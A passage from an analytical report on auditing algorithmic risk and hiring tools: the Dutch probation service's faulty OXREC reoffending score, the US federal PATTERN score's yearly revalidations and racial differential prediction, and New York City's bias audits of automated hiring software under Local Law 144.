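The two errors that cancelled out are a good reason to test software again after a repair. If a programmer corrects only the swap, short-term prisoners go from the right formula to the wrong one. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote to parliament that the service had repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025 and had made "some" adjustments after an earlier check. It described the error with short-term prisoners in a footnote, but did not say whether the service had repaired that one too. The service has promised to verify the whole implementation before it uses OXREC again.

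### What the 21% measures

To estimate how much the errors mattered, the inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, first as the developers intended and then as the service's software did it.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
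| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of combinations with risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For any reoffending, the software assigned the wrong category in about 21% of combinations, more often too low than too high. Swapping the two formulas had less effect for violent reoffending because they differ less there.

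The simulation provides strong evidence that the software was wrong. An auditor can run it without personal data or waiting to see who reoffends, and can repeat it exactly after every update. It is much weaker as an estimate of how many people got the wrong category, because it counts each combination once, however rare it is in practice. For instance, half of the combinations describe women, although most people who come before the criminal courts are men.

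In an invented example, the software misplaces 24% of the combinations that describe prisoners and 12% of the others. If three-quarters of the simulated combinations but only a quarter of the real cases concern prisoners, the overall error is 21% in the simulation and 15% among real people. The swap also raised the estimates of people who were not in prison. If they make up most of the caseload, overestimates may have been more common than the simulation suggests.

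The benchmark is also questionable. The Dutch version lacks two characteristics that are in the developers' model, migration background and serious mental illness, such as psychosis. The service removed migration background because the score would otherwise have distinguished directly by ethnicity, contrary to the Dutch constitution. Everyone instead gets 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. There were no Dutch data on serious mental illness, so the software treats everyone as having none. Officers cannot change this setting, so people who do have a serious mental illness get too low an estimate.

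The 21% includes the effect of leaving out both, so it partly measures the distance from a score that the service could not lawfully have used. A model retrained on Dutch data with migration background left out would have been a better benchmark, but none existed. The inspectorate itself explains that removing one characteristic changes the right weights for all the others, so the developers should have recalculated them.

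The Ministry of Justice and Security attributed the whole 21% to implementation defects, which would mean that correcting the code would solve the problem. The inspectorate did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the error would remain after the code was corrected.

The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a different figure, putting the error at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". Neither document explains the difference. It may be generous rounding, or the press office may have counted cases in which either category was wrong, which by the report's figures would be between 21% and 27%. The word "recommendations" is a bigger problem than the number, because the simulation did not use recommendations. It compared the software's outputs, which officers could and did depart from.

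### A warning in 2020 and no measurement

The service had also been warned about discrimination. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in the *Nederlands Juristenblad* (NJB), a Dutch law journal, that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so the score can act as a proxy for ethnicity even though the software doesn't use ethnicity as an input.

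The service replied that OXREC did not use ethnic variables. The minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status and not by origin. The inspectorate points out that neither explained why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity. Seena Fazel, who wrote the service's reply with two others, had also led the development of OXREC, so he was not an independent judge of it.

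In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for risk profiling, which it updated in 2025. The framework classes neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such proxies only under strict conditions. Among other things, it must show that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative, and it must keep monitoring quality.

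The service had done none of this. It had defended its use of neighbourhood scores by saying they had "minimal impact", changing the estimate by 0 to 2% on average. This defence made the first condition harder to meet, because a characteristic that barely changes the estimate can hardly improve it substantially.

The inspectorate concluded that the current use of OXREC was prohibited because of these two variables. The ministry accepted only that they might lead to indirect distinction, and left it to the service's improvement programme to find out whether they do and whether this would be justified. In a dispute, the inspectorate's position would probably depend on whether a court accepted the institute's classification as enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The inspectorate based its finding on the inputs and did not compare scores or errors between ethnic groups, so the finding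 does not show how large any disparity is.

As a first step, the service could have recalculated a year of past scores without neighbourhood and income, counted how many people changed category, and checked whether the predictions became worse. This would not have required knowing anyone's ethnicity. According to the inspectorate, the service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination in the five years after Van Dijck's article.

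The service had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment for OXREC or the three other tools, although European data protection law requires one for profiling of this kind. It had an assessment of its advisory process as a whole, but this did not mention the algorithms.

### How much the officers relied on the score

Officially, OXREC only supports the officer's judgement. The service describes it as a mirror for checking an opinion the officer has already formed, and officers may depart from the score if they give reasons. The service introduced this combination to keep officers from relying on gut feeling.

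The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid doubted that it worked this way in practice. Officers completed OXREC just before giving their final judgement, and the software asked for that judgement immediately after displaying the result. This carries a risk of anchoring, where people stay close to the first number they see. Officers also could not see the weights, so they could not tell which characteristics had produced a high score or for whom the tool was unreliable.

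A podcast in the service's training material told officers that their judgement without OXREC was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that an officer who thought the risk was medium when the score was low could check whether the percentage was one or two points short of medium, and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. But the software's estimates for any reoffending were off by about five or six points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

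The five officers interviewed differed in how much they relied on the score. Some gave it as much weight as their own assessment, said it saved them thinking and explaining, or let it settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. Five people are too few to establish how common either attitude is.

The service's figures, which cover far more cases, show that the final judgement matched OXREC 78% of the time in 2023 and 2024. But this does not prove that officers deferred to the score, because it is based on much of the same information they use, such as the criminal record, and their judgements would often match it anyway. A better test would be to have officers record a judgement before and after they see the score, and to count how often they change their minds. An auditor could ask for this in a sample of cases every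 year.

### Repair, pause and the people already scored

The inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The service paused OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At its usual rate, OXREC would have produced about 25,000 more scores in between, though some of these came after the swap was fixed.

Member of parliament Struijs asked why nobody had stopped the algorithm earlier. State secretary Van Bruggen answered that a responsible pause needed new working arrangements for many officers, and that an earlier date had not been feasible (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). The inspectorate had some sympathy for the state secretary's position. It considered it logical to repair the defects as soon as possible or stop using OXREC, but acknowledged that it had not studied how a pause would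 affect the service's work. The service had warned it of very adverse consequences. Yet the replacement is fairly simple. Officers now use their structured professional judgement, with safeguards such as a second reader or a discussion with colleagues.

The ministry and the service want to resume using OXREC once the improvements are complete, because they believe it makes advice more efficient and consistent. The service has accepted all the recommendations and commissioned the missing data protection assessment. It has also started a programme to improve how it manages algorithms, with an evaluation protocol and an accountability document for each tool. The state secretary promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

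The inspectorate did not examine how the wrong scores affected the officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note to the state secretary, acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. Someone may therefore lose their liberty because their risk was estimated too high, or the public may get less protection than the court would have wanted because it was estimated too low.

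The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid regretted the errors but told parliament that it was impossible to establish whether they had led to different advice, let alone different sentences. Advice always rests on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct years later.

This is probably right for a single case, but the service may still be able to check past assessments as a group. According to the inspectorate, it could have retrained OXREC on the data it has collected since 2018, so it seems to have kept many of the answers that officers entered. It could run the corrected software on those answers and list the people whose category changes, leaving aside serious mental illness, which officers could not record. This would replace the simulation's 21% with a count of real people. Those still in prison or under supervision could then ask for a new assessment.

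The effect on advice could also be estimated for groups. Among people whose correct estimate was just under 50%, the software wrongly placed some in the high category and left others in medium. If officers advised much stricter conditions for the first group than for otherwise similar people in the second, the wrong label probably made a difference. This analysis could not show whether a particular defendant's sentence would have been shorter, but it would show whether the problem was serious enough for the ministry to reopen files. In its letter, the ministry proposes neither step.

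### The dispute over whether OXREC is AI

The inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk AI system, which would bring it under the AI Act's requirements in August 2030. The service argued that OXREC was not an AI system because it does not keep learning during use, and so had made no preparations for these requirements.

In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article in the NJB, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject the service's argument but are less certain than the inspectorate about the conclusion. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional, but it must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The inspectorate found that OXREC does this, because its developers used the records of Swedish prisoners to work out how characteristics relate to reoffending, which the inspectorate regards as supervised machine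 learning.

The best argument on the other side is that one could reserve the word "infer" for models that learn their structure from data. In a Cox model, people choose the characteristics and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, say, young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction hard to maintain. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. The distinction depends partly on the discipline and the purpose, and OXREC's purpose is prediction, which the Act lists as a typical output of AI. The European Commission's guidelines also favour a broad reading, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

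A broad reading could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, which is probably more than the legislators intended. A narrow reading would exclude a score that can affect someone's liberty, even though the Act expressly lists the assessment of reoffending risk as high-risk. The article also questions why the inspectorate did not count the three sex-offender tools as AI. The inspectorate had reasoned that people devised the tools' rules, but those rules also come from statistical research.

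Whether OXREC counts as an AI system has limited bearing on a rights audit, because the swapped formulas were wrong under any definition and the laws on data protection and discrimination already applied. But if it does count as one, human review becomes more important, because the AI Act bans AI systems that predict crime from profiling alone. The inspectorate places OXREC outside the ban because an officer makes the final assessment. That argument would be much weaker if officers merely copied the score.

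### One early check and several later ones

One competent check would have found most of the technical errors. A tester could have invented a prisoner and a non-prisoner, calculated both risks by hand from the published formulas, and compared them with the results on screen, which would have revealed the swap immediately. Comparing the weights line by line would have exposed the wrong number for drug misuse. The check had to cover the service's own software because the developers' published model did not contain these errors.

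Two other problems were visible before 2018. Eleven of the thirteen characteristics were defined differently in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Having a job, for example, meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, while the Dutch definition also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. The model was also trained on data about prisoners, but the service meant to use it on suspects as well. A careful reviewer could have objected to both problems and to the lack of a data protection assessment.

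Other problems grew with time. The Swedish data are now between 16 and 24 years old, and a model that fits one generation of offenders may not fit the next. The 2020 warning and the human rights institute's framework both came after adoption, so no one approving the system in 2018 could have taken them into account. Officers may also rely on a score more as they get used to it. These problems need repeated checks, such as the yearly revalidation that US law requires for the federal prison risk score.

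Repeated checks would also have given the service a second chance to catch the swap. Scores from 2018 predict reoffending over two years, so by about 2021 the service could have compared them with actual reoffending. It would probably have seen prisoners reoffend more often than predicted and other people less often. That would have been a reason to check the code, though not proof of an error in it, because supervision may prevent some of the offences that a score predicts, and outdated data could also make the predictions inaccurate.

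The three sex-offender tools had problems even though the inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated each tool's result. The software did not produce the combined score that the manuals prescribe when officers use more than one tool. Only one of the three, STATIC-99R, had ever been validated in the Netherlands, on data from 1995 to 2002, and that study did not check whether the tool's risk categories matched actual reoffending rates. STATIC-99R also labels a risk of 19.6% "high", while OXREC uses that label only from 50% for any offence and 30% for a violent one. The software displays no percentage for the sex-offender tools, so an officer used to OXREC could easily misread the label.

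The inspectorate recommends that the service validate its tools periodically, retrain OXREC, and verify the software after every change. It does not set an interval for validation. It wants progress reports every six months, but the service is to write them itself.

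## The US federal prison risk score and its annual revalidation

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Department of Justice to review, validate and publish its risk score for federal prisoners, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), every year. The department published four reviews between January 2021 and August 2024, whereas the Dutch probation service used its risk score for seven years without revalidating it. The US reviews found scoring errors, which the department corrected, and racial disparities, which persist.

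### What the score affects

PATTERN estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend within three years of release. Reoffending means a return to federal custody or any new arrest, but traffic arrests count only if they are for drunk driving. Each sex has its own two scales, a "general" scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. The Federal Bureau of Prisons adds up points for characteristics such as age, criminal record and conduct in prison. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points and a long criminal record adds as many as 40, while completing eleven or more prison programmes takes off 12. A total of up to 5 points is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high.

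The boundary between low and medium matters most because it affects how soon people leave prison. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the conditions. The credits count towards early supervised release or a transfer to a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners who are at minimum or low risk on both the general and the violent scale, and whose level has not risen over two consecutive assessments, earn 15 days instead of 10, or about 60 extra days a year. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the bureau will apply any of their credits.

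The duty to audit the score is unusually specific. The *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), written for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, quotes it in full. Every review must include a statistical validation and compare "rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners" to find unwarranted disparities, including those between demographic groups. Another provision requires the department to reduce such disparities as far as possible but does not define how large is too large.

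### Forty thousand people scored in retrospect

The most recent review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in August 2024. It covers people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019). The consultants who carried it out first left out people whom another authority wanted to detain and those known to have died within three years, which left 42,717. They then excluded 2,424 whose first prison classification followed an older procedure and lacked data that PATTERN needs, leaving 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women).

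The bureau did not start using PATTERN until January 2020, so nobody had scored these people while they were in prison. The consultants later calculated scores from prison records for each person's first and last classifications. They then checked who had reoffended one, two and three years after release. After three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had reoffended, and 18.9% of the men and 5.5% of the women had been rearrested for violence.

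They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores ranked reoffenders above other people. The last scores before release had AUCs between .745 and .776, depending on the scale and the length of follow-up, compared with .68 for the Dutch score. The risk levels also separated people well. On the men's general scale, 9.6% of those at minimum risk reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium risk and 77.5% at high risk.

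A good AUC in every racial group is compatible with unequal treatment, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten points to every Black man's score would leave the AUC for Black men exactly as it was, but it would move many of them from low to medium risk. The comparison that the Act asks for is more revealing. The counts in the review's appendix give these three-year reoffending rates on the men's general scale:

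| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 20% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 87% |

Black men classed as medium risk reoffended about as often as Native American men classed as low risk, but only the Native American men were on the favourable side of the cutoff between low and medium risk. Some of the figures are based on few people. For example, only 34 Native American men were classed as minimum risk.

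### The test for differential prediction

The table has a weakness, which is that each risk level covers a wide range of scores. If most white men at medium risk had 53 points and most Black men had 41, the white men ought to reoffend more often. The consultants therefore used logistic regression to compare people with the same score. For each of the four scales they estimated

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × score + *c*

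where *p* is the chance of reoffending and *c* is a separate number for each racial or ethnic group, set at zero for white people. If the score means the same for everyone, *c* should be close to zero for every group. A negative *c* means that members of the group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the score overpredicts their risk relative to white people. A positive *c* means that it underpredicts their risk. This is a test of calibration, with differential prediction as the name for failing it.

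The consultants also ran a version in which the gap could widen or narrow as scores rise, but this mostly made no significant difference. They converted the results into average differences in the chance of reoffending, in percentage points:

| Compared with white people with the same score | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
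| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 (n.s.) |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 (n.s.) | −2.1 (n.s.) | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +2.2 (n.s.) |

Here "n.s." means not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The review's summary lists Asian women among the groups whose general risk the score overpredicts, but that result is based on only 96 women and narrowly misses significance. The findings for Black and Hispanic people on the general scales are much firmer.

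The violent scales err in the other direction for Black prisoners, but this does not offset the error in the general scales. A prisoner must score below the cutoff on both, so a violent score that is too low does not help a Black man whose general score is too high.

Prisoners convicted of certain offences cannot earn these credits, and only 57% of the men in the review were eligible. The review gives separate accuracy figures for eligible people but does not compare racial groups among them, even though the line between low and medium risk matters most for those who are eligible.

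### A man with forty points

A hypothetical prisoner is a Black man of 34 with no history of violence or escape and no incidents in prison. On the general scale, he gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal record, and loses 2 for having finished high school and 3 for completing one prison programme. His total of 40 is one point above the limit for low risk. He has 18 points on the violent scale, well within the low range, so the general scale alone puts him in the higher-risk group.

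On the general scale, Black men's odds of reoffending are 0.71 times those of white men with the same score. Elsewhere in the review, each extra point goes with odds about 5% to 6% higher, so the difference is equivalent to about six or seven points (ln 0.71 divided by ln 1.05 or ln 1.06). A Black man with 40 points therefore has roughly the same chance of reoffending as a white man with 33 or 34, who would be comfortably in the low range. This is an average for Black men and may not hold for a particular man, but the score is also an estimate based on averages.

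If he is eligible for credits, he earns 10 days where the white man can earn 15, and he has to petition the warden to use them. Completing a second programme would lower his score to 37, but only some programmes count towards the score, and places are scarce. GAO read the files of 16 prisoners and found that 10 had been on a waiting list for at least one programme for more than two years.

### From scoring errors to a growing gap

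The first review, in January 2021, found that the tool itself needed correcting. Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, checked the data and code that a different team had used to build it. Some errors were in the published scoring sheets, which the bureau had followed. For example, the women's violent scale gave twice the intended points for a criminal record. Other errors were in the data used to set the weights, which counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme.

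When the consultants corrected the data, the weights changed for 37 of the 60 possible item values. They recalculated the scores of everyone in custody on 28 November 2020, and 5,130 men, or 4.2%, crossed the line between low and medium risk. The old version had rated 2,793 of them too high. The National Institute of Justice postponed the statistical validation until the tool was fixed, so the first annual revalidation did not include one, but it did find the errors within a year of the tool's introduction.

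The second review, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), presented a rebuilt version, PATTERN 1.3. The bureau had rescored 1,745 people whose risk level was wrong because of the faulty sheets. It had also compared the levels that staff calculated by hand with those from a computer program, and the two differed for more than 20% of people in custody. The bureau automated the calculation in August 2021.

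This review also tested version 1.3 for differential prediction on people released in different years. On the general scale, it found no significant difference for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but an overprediction of 2% for those released in 2016 and 3% for those released in 2017. For the 2019 releases, the overprediction was 6.6 points. An auditor who had looked only at the 2014 and 2015 releases would have cleared the scale for Black men. Among Black women, the overprediction rose from 6.9 points for 2018 releases to 7.9 for 2019, while for Hispanic men it fell from about 6 points to just over 4.

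In April 2022 the attorney general adopted version 1.3, which raised the boundary between low and medium risk on both general scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that this made more people eligible for the extra credits and increased the share of minority prisoners among them. The change also narrowed most of the racial gaps in who was placed in the lower-risk group. But it did not correct differential prediction, as the department acknowledged. A Black man just above the new boundary is still less likely to reoffend than a white man with the same score.

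Hester and Labrecque were independent of the original developers, but they helped to build version 1.3 and then reviewed it. They worked under contract to the National Institute of Justice, which belongs to the same department as the prisons. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a version of this work for the journal *Crime and Delinquency*, provides some outside scrutiny, but the reviews would benefit from more. For example, the 2024 text gives the share of white women in the higher-risk group on the general scale as 5.4%, while its table gives 19.6%. The 5.4% figure is for the violent scale.

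### Whether the department has kept the yearly duty

The reviews appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, at intervals of 11, 15 and 17 months. By early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published another for more than two years. In January 2026, a list on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page contained no later review of PATTERN. (A September 2024 report with almost the same title covers a different tool, which assesses prisoners' needs.) The web page for GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) has updates up to July 2026 and does not mention a newer PATTERN review. In September the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office for the First Step Act, but the tasks it listed do not specifically include revalidating the score.

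GAO nevertheless concluded in January 2026 that the department had validated PATTERN annually, as the Act requires, even though it dated the latest review to August 2024. GAO may have counted the reviews by the years in their titles, since there is one each for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023, but that would still leave 2024 and 2025 without one. I think the department met the duty loosely until 2024 and has since broken it. The Act's requirement of a yearly report to Congress expired in 2025, but the duty to revalidate is in another section.

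In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the government relied on this duty, describing PATTERN as reviewed and validated annually. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, a prisoner argued that the tool did not comply with the Act and was depriving him of credits. The court granted the government's motion to dismiss.

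The missing review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. It matters more than most because it would have been the first to include people whom the bureau had scored with PATTERN before their release. The National Institute of Justice had warned that the results would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic affected early releases and, together with the unrest of summer 2020, may have changed whom the police arrested. The results would therefore need to be read with caution, but that hardly justifies not publishing them.

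### Measuring a decision years later

Even a punctual review would describe the past. The last people in the 2024 review left prison in September 2019, their three-year follow-up ended in September 2022, and the results came out 23 months after that. The delay is longer still if one counts from the decision. When the bureau scores someone *S* years before release, the follow-up lasts *F* years and the analysis takes *P* years, the result arrives

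*S* + *F* + *P*

years after the score. Suppose the bureau rated a man medium risk in January 2022, with four years left to serve. He left prison in January 2026, his follow-up will end in January 2029, and at the pace of the last review the result will appear around the end of 2030. By then he will have been free for almost five years, and a finding that the score was too high will be of no use to him.

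The department could shorten this wait. The consultants repeated the test for differential prediction with one-year and two-year outcomes and found much the same pattern, so a preliminary result after one year would give a warning two years earlier. That result would be based on fewer recorded offences and be less certain for small groups.

Because the reviews score people in retrospect, they also test a slightly different tool from the one in use. The bureau gives prisoners credit for education if they are only on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course, whereas the validated version requires them to have enrolled. This credit is worth one point for men and three on the women's general scale. As with the Dutch score, an auditor could find such a mismatch straight away by recalculating a sample of current scores.

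### Arrests as a measure of reoffending

The reviews count someone as a reoffender if the police arrest them, even if no court convicts them. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate how often Black people reoffend, and the score overpredicts their reoffending by more than the test shows. Suppose that among men with the same score, 50 of every 100 white men and 43 of every 100 Black men are rearrested, a measured gap of 7. If 5 of those 43 would not have been arrested had they been white, the comparable figure is 38 and the true gap is 12.

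The same problem affects the score itself, which gives up to 40 points for a criminal record. Heavier policing of Black men would raise their scores by adding to their criminal records, and then make those scores look justified by leading to more new arrests. Heavier policing could also explain some of the apparent underprediction for Native Americans, and for Black men on the violent scale.

The National Institute of Justice notes that changes in arrest rates by group may also have contributed to the trend over time. But it says these changes cannot fully explain the overprediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

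### Why the department keeps the score, and what it plans

The National Institute of Justice calls differential prediction a form of racial bias and its leading concern about PATTERN. It has not proposed dropping the score, mainly because PATTERN predicts well in all the larger groups and its risk levels separate people with very different reoffending rates. It also finds that prisoners can improve their scores. Among men with at least two assessments, 30.5% ended at a lower risk level on the general scale than they started, and only 3% ended at a higher one. Of those who moved down, 35.5% reoffended, compared with 64.8% of those who moved up. Ageing accounted for about a third of the average fall in men's scores, and the rest came from other changes, such as completing programmes.

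The institute also argues, correctly, that no score can satisfy every definition of fairness. Equal error rates conflict with equal predictive values (here, the share of people rated higher-risk who go on to reoffend), as with the city's housing benefit score. But PATTERN achieves neither for Black men. On the general scale, 66% of the Black men rated higher-risk reoffended, compared with 72% of the white men. Among those who did not reoffend, PATTERN had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men higher-risk. The conflict between definitions could excuse one of these gaps, but it does not explain why both disadvantage Black men.

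I am more persuaded by the argument that PATTERN has to work for five groups, while most research covers two. The simplest statistical fix would take six or seven points off every Black man's score. By the same calculation, it would add about twelve to fourteen points to every Native American man's score, and many of these men would lose credits. It would also make a prisoner's release date depend openly on race, which US courts would probably not allow. The department is therefore looking for changes to the items, the data or the model that would narrow the gaps indirectly.

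Its most concrete plan is to replace arrests with convictions as the outcome. Experts and advocates it consulted in 2022 had urged a narrower definition like this. In September 2023 the bureau announced a partnership with a data science programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to build the necessary records. The institute expects that the change could reduce some of the differential prediction, but in 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the researchers could collect and use the data.

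Counting convictions instead of arrests would exclude arrests that prosecutors or courts found baseless. The count would still depend partly on whom the police choose to stop, since most convictions begin with an arrest. Convictions also come later than arrests, sometimes by a year or more, so the department would have to extend the follow-up or miss the slower cases.

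## New York City's annual bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU's AI Act does not require independent auditors to check a system's effects on people at fixed intervals. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. Some employers have published more than one annual audit, so the law provides an example of repeated auditing, though many employers have published one or none.

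### Which tools the law covers

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. The law covers the tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rule that the city later adopted to apply the law, included in the same source, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff.

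Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. A bank and an insurer might use the same program to score CVs. If the bank gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and an interview, the law applies. If the insurer gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, it does not. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), point out that an applicant can meet the same tool at two employers and have the law's protection at only one of them. The insurer also determines the weights itself, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

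At least ten business days before using a tool, a covered employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because the applicant has a disability.

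### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

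Many tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can differ greatly from the share the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 140 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

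An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. There is a good reason for this exemption, since a single selection can change a small group's impact ratio considerably. In the city's worked example, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But the exemption also means that an audit may not show how a tool treats the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

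The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website before it uses the tool, but the audit has no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish that figure, keep using the tool, and comply fully with Local Law 144. It may still be breaking other discrimination laws, which the city's Commission on Human Rights and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforce. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists a missing audit, summary or notice as things people can report under the law, but not a bad audit result.

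So the law produces a table of ratios but no finding.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers sampled were firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are more informative about office jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

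Wright and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot know whether the other 373 employers broke the law, and they call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report where applicants won't find it, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and another said it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs.

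Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines for a full year total at most about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. In interviews by Lara Groves and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

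The audits that employers did publish look reassuring. The 18 reports included duplicates, and the 13 distinct ones contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. People often cite the result as "96% above 0.8". That percentage refers to impact ratios, and it would be wrong to say that 96% of employers or of audits had no low ratio. (Nine out of 386 is also closer to 2% than to 4%, a discrepancy that the study does not explain.)

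### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 44 reports from 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women.

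This sounds like a contradiction of the earlier study, but much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The city's example of a complete audit has 23 impact ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios are low and they are scattered at random, the chance that an audit of this size contains at least one is

1 − (377/386)^23 ≈ 0.42

So a large share of audits can contain a low ratio even when very few ratios overall are low. For the same reason, one low ratio in an audit is weak evidence of discrimination, particularly if the group is small.

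Auditors did not all calculate the ratio in the same way. It is supposed to compare each group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The auditors had compared groups with something else, in one case with the most selected group among those large enough to include. Two of the tools look for signs of cheating in tests. For these, the "selected" applicants were those flagged for possible cheating, so a low ratio was better for the group. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

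Some claims about the audits went well beyond what the figures supported. One auditor gave verdicts such as "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but its public summary did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

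### Other employers' records and invented applicants

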